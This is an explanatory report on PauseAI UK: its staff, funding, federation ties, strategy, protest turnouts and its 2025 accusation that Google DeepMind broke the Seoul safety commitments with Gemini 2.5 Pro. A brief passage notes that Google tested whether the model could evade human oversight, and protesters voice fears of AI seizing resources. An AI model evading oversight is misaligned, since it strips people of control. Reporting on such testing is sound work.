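# PauseAI UK: its protests, its lobbying and its place in the PauseAI federation

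## What is PauseAI UK, who runs it, and how does it relate to PauseAI Global?

PauseAI UK is the British chapter of PauseAI, an international campaign that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful frontier AI until developers can do it safely. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those being trained to surpass them. The chapter stages protests, lobbies politicians, and recruits and trains volunteers. It is small, with a director, Joseph Miller, and a deputy director, Matilda da Rui, and spends about £100,000 a year.

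According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded the parent campaign in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he was worried about existential risk from AI (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or does comparably permanent damage). The campaign's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

### The pause

PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty for all UN member states that would create an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval before training a model above a certain size, and again before deploying it. They could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had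 more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its abilities seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. Leading developers exceeded these limits long ago, so the treaty would now stop them from training successors to products they already sell.

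Chips would make such a treaty enforceable, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and their supply chain runs through few companies. Inspectors could track the chips, visit data centres and chip factories, monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI conceded that this works only while training is expensive. Once someone can train a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars, tracking chips no longer helps. PauseAI suggested that governments should then consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting improvements in computer hardware, which are far more intrusive controls than a halt at a handful of companies.

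In April 2026 PauseAI (2026) published a revised proposal, which names the agency the AI Safety Agency (AISA) and adds a veto. A "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could block the deployment of a superhuman AI system even after the agency had found it safe, and could also object to the system's instructions or values. The proposal does not specify how large the coalition must be. Miller argues that the veto would give a bargaining position to countries that fear missing out on the benefits, and would let democracies stop an authoritarian state from using such a system against its own people.

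The campaign has shifted its emphasis. The 2024 proposal urged individual countries, above all the United States, to act at once, and also asked for a treaty. When Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, later objected that a pause would leave the technology for other nations to exploit, the chapter replied in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it was not asking for a unilateral halt while others raced ahead. In September 2025 PauseAI also dropped the word "temporary" from its public statement, because some readers took it as a forecast that the halt would be short. The halt might not be short, since the 2024 proposal allowed that nobody may ever find a way to make such systems safe, in which case nobody should ever train them.

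### From two protesters to a paid staff

Alistair Stewart organised the first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Miller, a researcher in technical AI safety, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he was the only person who turned up. For two years the chapter remained largely a volunteer effort. Miller largely ran it alone until mid-2025, when he began to give it most of his time, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, his 2026 review of the chapter's work.

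Miller says he volunteered for two and a half years before he drew a salary for running the chapter, which suggests he was first paid in late 2025. PauseAI had advertised a paid post for a UK lead in September 2025, after winning a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. According to the biographical note to Miller's *The story of AI might be this* (2026), he starts a doctorate at Oxford in autumn 2026. PauseAI UK says he is pursuing it alongside the directorship.

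Da Rui, who has a background in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend) and non-profit organising, joined as deputy director in the year that Miller's review covers. A board of four oversees them both: Miller; Meindertsma; David Wood, an author and the chair of London Futurists; and Jonathan Bostock, an alignment researcher. Miller says PauseAI has never paid the other three. Directors of small organisations often sit on their own boards, but it matters more here because the chapter relies on its board to vet donors.

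Volunteers have set up local groups outside London with the chapter's help, including one for the West of England. The chapter has also built an online platform, Catalyse, where volunteers take on tasks or start their own projects. PauseAI Global is considering it for the whole federation.

The staff did much of their first year's work for Global. The chapter ran both of the movement's PauseCon conferences, which train volunteers to organise, speak in public and lobby. The first took place in London in June 2025, with over 50 people by PauseAI's count and around 60 by Miller's. The second, originally planned for that December, took place in Brussels in February 2026. Da Rui and Global's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, put attendance there at about eighty people from fifteen countries. It closed with a public conference in the European Parliament, where the speakers included the computer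 scientist Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act. Global and the chapter both cite the Brussels events when they ask for money, so a donor comparing the two appeals could count the same work twice.

### A chapter in a federation

PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives its founding date as 13 February 2024 and names Meindertsma as chairman. In April 2025 PauseAI described its national groups as typically having their own legal entities, but the British group still operated as a division of Global and did not solicit donations independently.

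That changed with the federation. PauseAI Global's Federation Charter of 26 March 2026 (PauseAI Global, 2026) distinguishes local groups, which are informal and need approval to use PauseAI's resources, from chapters, which must show that they can sustain campaigns and keep a core team together. PauseAI UK is now a legally distinct chapter that raises its own money and runs its own campaigns, but Global still has considerable leverage. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that Global can revoke, they may add to Global's core documents but not contradict them, and they pass important press requests to its communications director. Global also intends to take ownership of the web domains and social media channels that chapters depend on, but had not finished doing so by June 2026. Meindertsma chairs one organisation's board and sits on the other's.

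PauseAI US is separate from this structure. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) profiles its founder and executive director, Holly Elmore, among the leaders of the American groups. It has its own funding, including a $200,000 grant listed in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). Outsiders could understandably miss the separation, since in early 2026 PauseAI still listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters.

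This caused trouble when Global sought funding. In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes published a long appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which described PauseAI US in one line as a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody could judge Global without understanding what the American organisation had done, and that people seeking funds owed donors a fuller history. Da Rui replied that the shared past was not central to an already long post, that Global wanted to get its account right, and that it would say more. The commenter did not expect much to come of this. A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that no disclaimer could work, because organisations that share a name each take credit and blame for what the other does.

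A LessWrong post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* had appeared by the start of September. Some of the comments discussed whether Elmore condemns people in public without arguing the case closely enough. The disendorsement makes clear that Global no longer wants to be held responsible for PauseAI US, but it doesn't provide the history that the commenter had asked for, and it left both organisations using the PauseAI name.

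### Money

Global funded the chapter until the end of June 2026. Miller puts the total cost of staff and activities at around £100,000 a year and says that Global had paid all of it. Fournes puts PauseAI's total worldwide budget since 2023 at less than $600,000. Global received a grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2025 but did not publish the amount when it announced the grant. In June 2026, Global had only enough money to last until October, so it could not fund the British chapter for much longer.

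PauseAI UK turned to the public for funding. On Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, it reported raising about £13,000 from individual donors and members over two months, and having enough in hand for about three months at minimal spending. It raised about £6,500 a month, against running costs of roughly £8,300. The gap looks small enough to close, but donations in the first weeks of an appeal are a poor guide to a year's income. By comparison, the French chapter had over a hundred paying members and its own payroll by mid-2026.

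Who has funded the chapter since then is unclear, partly by design. Miller has written that a large fraction of the money available to it comes only on condition that the donor's name is never made public. His solution is to have larger donors disclose information privately to the chapter. Anyone giving more than £1,000 must supply basic details, and anyone giving more than £10,000 must also explain where the money comes from, whether they act for a third party or a foreign power, and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the money, and outsiders have to trust its judgment. Miller worries that a donor with a stake in one AI company might want the campaign to target a rival. He would prefer full disclosure, and admits that secret donors make a pause look like a fringe opinion when the chapter's purpose is to make it look like common sense.

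### The strategy and its two scenarios

PauseAI UK sees its main job as giving worried people something to do and turning them into a constituency that politicians notice. It puts less emphasis on persuading people that AI is dangerous, because Miller expects advances in AI to do that. Miller pictures the public as a bell curve, with each person placed by how much evidence it would take to alarm them, and more people becoming alarmed as AI improves. Some support for this approach comes from Brussels, where, according to da Rui and Fournes, the Green MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public backing.

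The chapter's messaging accordingly stresses the future risks of human-level and superhuman AI over the harms AI does now, partly because the chapter considers the future risks graver and partly because it expects a movement built on them to grow faster. It stays out of party politics and rules out violence. The rule against violence took on practical importance in April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and, Goldman reported, groups campaigning against AI faced questions.

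It is hard for the chapter to keep to its message. It treats job losses and autonomous weapons as steps towards extinction, and it has marched beside Pull the Plug, a British group concerned mainly with present harms and democratic control. One LessWrong commenter on the June appeal complained that, from what they had seen, the British chapter did not keep the focus on existential risk. An Australian volunteer in the same thread guessed that about half of those who join there care much less about extinction than about other grievances. Another worry in the thread was that a mass movement is easy to hijack, so that the political will it builds ends up entrenching the AI companies. Da Rui accepted that PauseAI bears the burden of proof here. Her main safeguard is a demand so plain that supporters would notice if someone swapped it for another.

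Miller sketches two ways this might lead to a pause. In one, PauseAI UK becomes a special-interest lobby with 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers, like the American sugar lobby. Every MP would hear constantly from 20 volunteers in their constituency, and after an alarming AI incident the volunteers would protest outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opened negotiations. (Twenty volunteers in each of 650 constituencies would require 13,000 people, not 10,000.) In the other, protests keep doubling every seven months until a serious but survivable AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster, and the prime minister commits to talks on a global pause.

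In June 2026 a commenter who admired Miller and wanted the chapter funded pressed him on its odds and asked how many dedicated volunteers it had. Miller said about 20 people put in more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 fairly reliably come to events when asked. Growing from 20 to 10,000 takes nine doublings, or a little over five years at seven months each. Miller gave a 20% chance of getting there before AI transforms society, and about 50% if the chapter had ten staff. He also loosened the definition of a dedicated volunteer to anyone who spends five hours a month on PauseAI, including time at protests.

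For the mass-movement route, the commenter multiplied three rough probabilities to get 0.5%: a 50% chance that protests keep doubling, a 10% chance that a suitable disaster occurs, and a 10% chance that the government responds as hoped. The commenter added that one would still have to ask whether the crowds would have come without PauseAI, and how much Britain could influence other countries.

Miller replied that the last two factors are not independent. A government that would normally ignore a march might well act after a disaster, so the relevant number is the chance of a response *given* a disaster, which he called fairly high. He also raised the chance of the disaster itself to 0.3. He is right to use the conditional probability. He gave no number for it, but if we take 0.5 as an illustration, the product becomes 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%, fifteen times the commenter's figure. He conceded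 that nobody should take the seven-month doubling time literally. On what the chapter itself adds, he pointed out that London has had larger AI protests than any other city, but acknowledged "a million confounders".

Events three months later tested the second scenario on a small scale. After news of AI agents hacking companies, and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Foot gives no source for the number and does not explain what signing up involved. A year earlier, PauseAI had claimed just over 600 members worldwide. Miller spoke of "huge numbers of people joining for the first time", but it is unclear whether they became active members or paid for any new staff. Some of this interest led to protest, and Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street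 Over AI*, puts attendance at around 1,000 for the rally of 21 November that PauseAI called its largest. The government's response in September was milder than the scenario requires. Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, told the Trades Union Congress that ministers should heed the warnings and were ready to work with international partners, but she did not offer negotiations on a pause.

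## What protests has PauseAI UK held, and how large have they been?

PauseAI UK's protests have grown from two people outside an office in May 2023 to about 1,000 marching on Downing Street in November 2026. Most of the attendance figures for the protests in between come from the organisers, or from people who read them off the organisers' charts.

### 2023: from Google DeepMind to Bletchley Park

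Stewart and Miller held a protest at Google DeepMind's King's Cross office to call for a worldwide moratorium on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The organisers had hoped for up to 30 people. Valentine Jones reports in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* that the two men set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies.

PauseAI lists four more London protests that June and July. One was on 29 June, outside the government's Office for AI. For that protest, PauseAI (2023) urged the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to halt AI development in Britain before other countries did. Sunak had just put £100 million into an AI safety taskforce, but he had also said it should speed up Britain's AI capability. The protesters argued that a national pause would set a precedent and make a global one more likely. The chapter has since moved away from this position.

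On 21 October PauseAI held its first big international protest day, with events planned in seven cities in six countries, including one in London's Parliament Square. Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, previewed it as the group's "biggest protest yet" and said it would call for a global moratorium. Stewart's worries ranged from job losses and disinformation to mass surveillance and an AI takeover, so the British campaign mixed present harms with extinction from the start. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another campaign group, later confirmed that the protests had gone ahead but gave no turnout for London. Miller has since written that the chapter's largest protest up to mid-2025 drew fewer than 50 people, so by that account the London protest also drew fewer than 50.

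Eleven days later PauseAI took its demand to the first AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), government leaders met people from industry, academia and civil society there to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely.

PauseAI (2023) asked policymakers to ban companies from building a superintelligence, and to apply regulations and hardware restrictions before training starts, because a dangerous ability is very hard to stop from spreading once a model has it. It told companies that it understood they were locked in a race, and asked them to support a pause in principle, to show the world that they would rather not build the technology if they had the choice. It asked delegates to put safety ahead of economic growth.

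Matt Clifford, who organised the summit as Sunak's representative, had already rejected the main demand, saying that "Pausing AI development now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the meeting. PauseAI replied that the government was relying on out-of-date forecasts. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, the expected date of the first artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) had moved from 2047 to 2026 in eighteen months. The government had acknowledged the risks, so Clifford and the protesters disagreed mainly about how much time there was to deal with them.

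*What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) describes PauseAI's protesters standing in the rain outside a park closed off by high metal fences, road blocks and dozens of police. The delegates would have had trouble hearing them. Their placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, told Rowley that he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to adulthood and did not think the world was on track for that. He expected a machine smarter than people to take the resources they need to survive, or to make the planet unliveable, perhaps by starting a nuclear winter to cool its servers. John Angus, a local man, was more worried about work, since the town had nothing new except nail bars and takeaways. Sunak warned against being alarmist.

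Rowley didn't give a headcount. The only turnout figure for that month is about 20, an estimate based on the data in his review by the commenter who questioned Miller's projections in June 2026. PauseAI also noted coverage in New Scientist, so the protest reached a national audience despite its small size, because it was connected to a major news story.

Leaders and companies at the summit agreed that the risks from advanced AI were significant and that testing was important, according to *First AI Safety Summit* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* presented a participant's view that the summit "moved the world forward on AI safety". But the summit did not move towards PauseAI's demand that governments step in before anyone trains a model, since most testing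 happens after training.

### Before the Seoul and Paris summits

PauseAI timed its next two London protests to summits abroad. On 13 May 2024, a week before governments met in Seoul, protesters gathered outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to call on governments to regulate AI companies and freeze the development of new cutting-edge models. The protest was part of a day of action in thirteen countries, according to *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024). The commenter again put London's turnout at about 20. The campaign had spread to more countries in six months but had apparently not grown in London.

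In February 2025, before the Paris summit, around 20 people met in Parliament Square. This is the best-supported of the early counts because it comes from a newspaper report, by Valentine Jones. The group wanted the leaders in Paris to agree a treaty on a pause. A leaked draft of the summit's statement had shown little progress on safety regulation, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend. Miller complained that governments were racing ahead "with no consent from society".

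### The King's Cross march

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK marched with other groups for the first time. The March Against the Machines set off from OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and passed the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, stopping at each for speeches.

PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause in principle, meaning that they would accept one if every other company and country paused at the same time and independent auditors checked that they had. It had asked companies for much the same at Bletchley. Since then, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had told an interviewer that he would support a pause, so the march concentrated on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. An executive gives up little by agreeing, because the conditions depend on everyone else. That makes the demand easier to win, but a company could grant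 it and change nothing. The pledges could still help PauseAI, because politicians could no longer assume that the industry would oppose a treaty.

PauseAI's main partner was Pull the Plug. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the group in late 2025 to campaign for legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Campaigners who worry about AI's present harms have often been at odds with those who worry about extinction. Those focused on present harms suspect that talk of future catastrophe distracts from people AI is already hurting and makes the companies' products sound more powerful than they are. Those focused on extinction think it has to come first because it would be so much worse than anything else. The two groups also compete for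 the attention of the same journalists and politicians. Lurken told Transformer that both sides had good points and that nobody had to choose between them.

The protesters agreed that AI should slow down, but not on a policy. Fournes, of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all "arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". But a citizens' assembly could decide against a pause, and a pause on frontier models would not help an illustrator whose work a company has already used for training. PauseAI kept its own demand and sign-up page.

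At the march, PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk and autonomous weapons, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. Many of the marchers who spoke to Transformer brought up data centres and water use. One picture-book maker had spent six hours on a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". The march drew people beyond PauseAI's usual supporters, but some of those supporters were unhappy with it. One who feared extinction felt that he had lent his support to a generic protest against big technology companies.

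Estimates of the turnout differ widely. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" on the day. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and reported that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion assembly afterwards. These two figures are compatible because people came and went. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a hostile account, put the opening rally at 100 activists, though others may have joined later. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), by a volunteer who took part, gives the turnout as "thousands", but nothing else supports that figure. Three hundred is the best estimate, though Miller himself calls it highly uncertain, because the crowd was too big for anyone to see all of it at once.

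PauseAI called the march the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI, but Transformer called the turnout tiny compared with London's protests for other causes. Miller listed coverage in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal.

### The surge of September 2026

In September 2026, PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street, demanding that the government stop companies from developing the next generation of AI. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dated the protest to Wednesday 16 September. Foot dated it to Tuesday 15 September, which is more likely to be right because his newspaper photographed the protesters and spoke to Miller there. Neither reported how many people came.

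Press accounts also differ on whose warning prompted the protest. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* linked it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI, then helped organise what Huck called an emergency protest. Miller also named Coxon. IBTimes UK instead pointed to Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, who had said he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade.

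Both accounts can be right. Coxon's resignation prompted the protest, and Hubinger gave newspapers a number to print. But the two warnings may have merged. Foot wrote of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger gave the same probability over ten years, which is a much less alarming forecast. Miller called 10% "somewhat optimistic" if there is no pause.

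Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up, but they may have joined a mailing list, signed a petition or become members, and they were not necessarily all British. Any of these takes less effort than attending a protest. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then no more than about 5% of them could have been among the roughly 1,000 people who marched that November.

Foot also reported that sceptics suspected the warnings were a marketing ploy, or part of the brinkmanship between the United States and China. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may please investors. After Bletchley, Peta Masters, a researcher quoted by King's College London, had already worried that the leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists and overclaiming.

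Miller told Foot that it was "totally understandable" to suspect a stunt, but that many of the world's top scientists agree about the risk. This answers only part of the charge. Some of those scientists, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley, are academics with no model to sell, and Coxon gave up his job at the company his warning was supposed to promote. But Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, and even a sincere warning can benefit the company it comes from. The charge is awkward for PauseAI, which often cites the statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It doesn't settle whether the fear is justified, though, because the companies could profit from it either way.

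### Two marches to Downing Street

On Saturday 21 November 2026, about 1,000 people walked from the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place to Downing Street to call for an AI pause and an international treaty. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, named PauseAI UK as the organiser and described most of the marchers as young. One protester compared a ban on superintelligence to the international ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Neither CiudadCCS nor Mills said who counted the marchers, so the number may well be PauseAI's own.

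In June, Miller set a target of holding a protest at least twice the size of February's, alongside a London event, within six months. The November march met the deadline and comfortably passed the 600 people needed, though the September news, which he could not have planned on, helped.

Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds of people followed the same route in another March Against the Machines, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills named Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug as the organisers, and *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), a Telugu-language report, listed both among those taking part. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited "any and all organisations and individuals" worried about AI, so PauseAI's members could join, and some probably did. But none of these accounts mentions PauseAI UK as a participant. The February coalition seems to have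 been for one march only, and by the end of the year the two groups were leading their own marches.

### Does turnout double every seven months?

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller wrote that attendance had grown "(very) roughly" exponentially, doubling about every seven months. If attendance rises from *a* to *b* over *m* months, the doubling time is *m* / log₂(*b*/*a*). Anyone can therefore check the figure with two counts, though the result depends heavily on which counts they use.

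| First count | Last count | Months between | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, November 2023 | 300, February 2026 | 28 | 7.2 |
| 20, November 2023 | 150, February 2026 | 28 | 9.6 |
| 40, November 2023 | 150, February 2026 | 28 | 14.7 |
| 20, February 2025 | 300, February 2026 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| 20, November 2023 | 1,000, November 2026 | 36.7 | 6.5 |
| 2, May 2023 | 1,000, November 2026 | 42 | 4.7 |

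The top row gives Miller's figure. Miller had said that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had equal numbers at the February 2026 protest, so the commenter objected that only half the crowd, 150 people, should count. Miller thought 150 was a little low, because many people were there for both groups and PauseAI had more sign-ups. But one attendee guessed that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one of PauseAI's.

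The early counts matter just as much, because an error of 20 people changes little in a crowd of 1,000 but doubles a crowd of 20. The third row uses an assumed turnout of 40 for November 2023, which is consistent with Miller's "fewer than 50". The commenter's figures are also uncertain. They listed five protests but gave only four numbers (20, 20, 40 and 150), none of which matches the figure of about 75 they had just given for the June 2025 protest. Transformer put turnout at that protest at a few dozen.

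The sign-up figures give Miller some support, because they cover PauseAI alone. The commenter counted just over 100 sign-ups for June 2025 and 227 for February 2026, a doubling time of about seven months. But this rate is based on a single interval, and filling in a form is easier than attending a protest.

Turnout in London stayed at about 20 from late 2023 to early 2025, if the commenter is right, and then rose steeply. That pattern could fit an exponential curve, but it could also fit a single jump around the time Miller began spending most of his week on the chapter. He said turnout was low in February 2025 because he had been busy, and that attendance always tracks the work that goes into organising. If so, the figures partly reflect how much he worked, and even accurate counts could not show that public alarm is rising in step with AI, as his strategy assumes. The protests are also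 hard to compare because some followed a summit or a news story, and a partner organisation brought its own supporters to one.

Miller accepted most of this and made a weaker claim instead, that the protests are getting bigger and the growth is speeding up. The November 2026 march supports him on size, since it drew about three times as many people as February's, apparently without Pull the Plug's help. But it came two months after the campaign's biggest burst of publicity, so the size of the next march, at a quieter time, will be a better test.

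## What did PauseAI UK accuse Google DeepMind of, and was it right?

In the summer of 2025, PauseAI UK ran a campaign accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It said the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time, without a safety report and without disclosing whether any government had tested it. PauseAI UK was right about the lack of disclosure. Its complaint about the testing itself is harder to prove, because Google had promised less than the campaign implied.

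### What Google had promised

Google and fifteen other companies agreed to the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The commitments are voluntary, and no country enforces them. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Paragraphs I, VII and VIII are the most relevant here.

In paragraph I the companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including before deployment. They were also to consider the results of internal and external tests "as appropriate", for example from independent evaluators, their home governments, or other bodies those governments think suitable. A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. The British institute, AISI, would therefore count only as an independent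 evaluator or as a body that the US government thought suitable.

In paragraph VII the companies promised public transparency about all this, except where publishing would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In paragraph VIII they promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models. A company that uses no outside testers can keep that promise by saying so. The text sets no deadline for publishing anything about a particular model, and it doesn't define deployment.

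### The release and the documents that followed

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without publishing anything about safety testing. Its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said on 3 April that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. According to TIME, she added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card at the full launch. Days earlier, Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. The Decoder reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it the company's "most in demand" model. The Gemini app kept the model's experimental label until 8 May, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into ‘preview’* (2025).

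Journalists drew attention to the missing safety report well before PauseAI's protest. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that Google said it had tested the model internally before release but did not answer when they asked whether the British or American safety institutes had evaluated it. Transformer also criticised the missing report that month.

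Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It contained performance scores and a few automated safety results, but nothing on dangerous capabilities or outside testers. One governance expert told Kahn and Nolan (2025) that the card was "meager" and "worrisome".

On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages. The new material, which also appears in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) as updated on 9 May, covers tests of whether the model could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, and whether it could speed up AI research or evade human oversight. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of its "critical capability levels", the points at which it thinks a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, though it had crossed an early-warning threshold for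 helping with cyberattacks. Google also mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them.

The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June and gave a much fuller account of the outside testing. Google had paid several groups to spend weeks testing the model with their own methods. Testers who role-played as attackers seeking chemical or biological weapons found its answers too general to be useful. Those who tested its hacking skills found it markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google described the testers only as civil society and commercial organisations, and did not mention any government.

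### The mock trial and the letter

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI held a mock trial of Google outside DeepMind's office in King's Cross. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* quoted the organiser, Ella Hughes, as saying that the company needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention". Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, wanted AI companies to face the same regulation as "a meat packer or a hairdresser". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was continuing to develop its testing and reporting, but did not address the charge.

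Before the protest, PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* advertised "more than 100 attendees", but turnout estimates range from a few dozen to about 75. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet, which is true on the higher estimate but may not be on the lower one.

PauseAI UK repeated the protest's three demands on 29 August in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories asked Google to:

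- define deployment so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models;
- disclose, for each release, which government agencies and outside groups are testing the model, and exactly when.

The letter does not mention a pause, so a signature is not evidence that a politician supports one.

Volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The press reported 60 signatories, but the letter's page lists 63: 14 MPs, 20 peers, two bishops, and 27 members of the devolved legislatures (ten in Scotland, ten in Northern Ireland and seven in Wales). The peers included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Support was broad, but only about 2% of MPs signed. Eight of the 14 were from the Greens or Plaid Cymru, and only three were from the governing Labour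 party.

Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London, and that other companies' apparent violations worried it too. OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, the same delay as for Google's first card, and xAI had published none for Grok 4. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) added that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. Google was behaving much like its competitors, which makes the choice of target look a little arbitrary but doesn't make the accusation wrong.

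Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March.

### Which promises did Google break?

Google's clearest failure was over paragraph VIII. For five months it did not disclose whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when reporters asked. PauseAI's background paper for the letter, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, called this an explicit violation.

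Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII commits companies to explaining their general practice, not to listing the testers of each model. Google (2025) had given such an explanation on 22 April in a transparency report to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It described how outside groups design their own tests, and mentioned that "a government body" had tested Gemini 1.5. But that example also weakens the defence, because it shows that Google could disclose a government's involvement in testing a particular model without revealing secrets. The June technical report would have been the obvious place to do the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google broke the promise in its ordinary meaning, then partly made up for it in August by answering a magazine's questions.

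The letter wasn't entirely fair on this point either. It described only a "minimal" model card published a month after the release, so a politician who read nothing else would not have learned that by August Google had also published the 17-page version and the technical report. PauseAI's background paper did acknowledge the later reports, but complained that none of them named the testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

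The late safety report drew the most attention, but the commitments offer less support for that complaint. PauseAI argued that the delay violated the spirit of paragraph I, but that paragraph is about assessing risks, not publishing the results. Paragraph VII, which promises transparency about a model's risks, is more relevant but has no deadline, so Google met its literal terms by publishing eventually. Still, most people would expect that promise to apply by the time they can use the model, and hundreds of millions of people had access for weeks before Google published its dangerous-capability results.

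Calling the release experimental does not excuse the delay. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared it to a carmaker inviting the public to send feedback when the brakes fail. In its report to the OECD, Google described gradual deployment as a critical safeguard, starting with internal testing, then trusted outside testers, then a small portion of users. Giving a model to every free user goes well beyond those steps. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new public releases, as Nolan and Kahn pointed out, and an experimental model that anyone can use is a public release.

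Whether Google broke paragraph I depends first on what it tested before 25 March. Google says it ran internal tests before the release, and PauseAI has not shown otherwise. But Google's documents leave some doubt about the tests for dangerous capabilities. In the April card, Google wrote that its evaluations "were held prior to release". That phrase does not appear in the May version, though this may have been only an editorial change. Google also wrote in the May version that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level.

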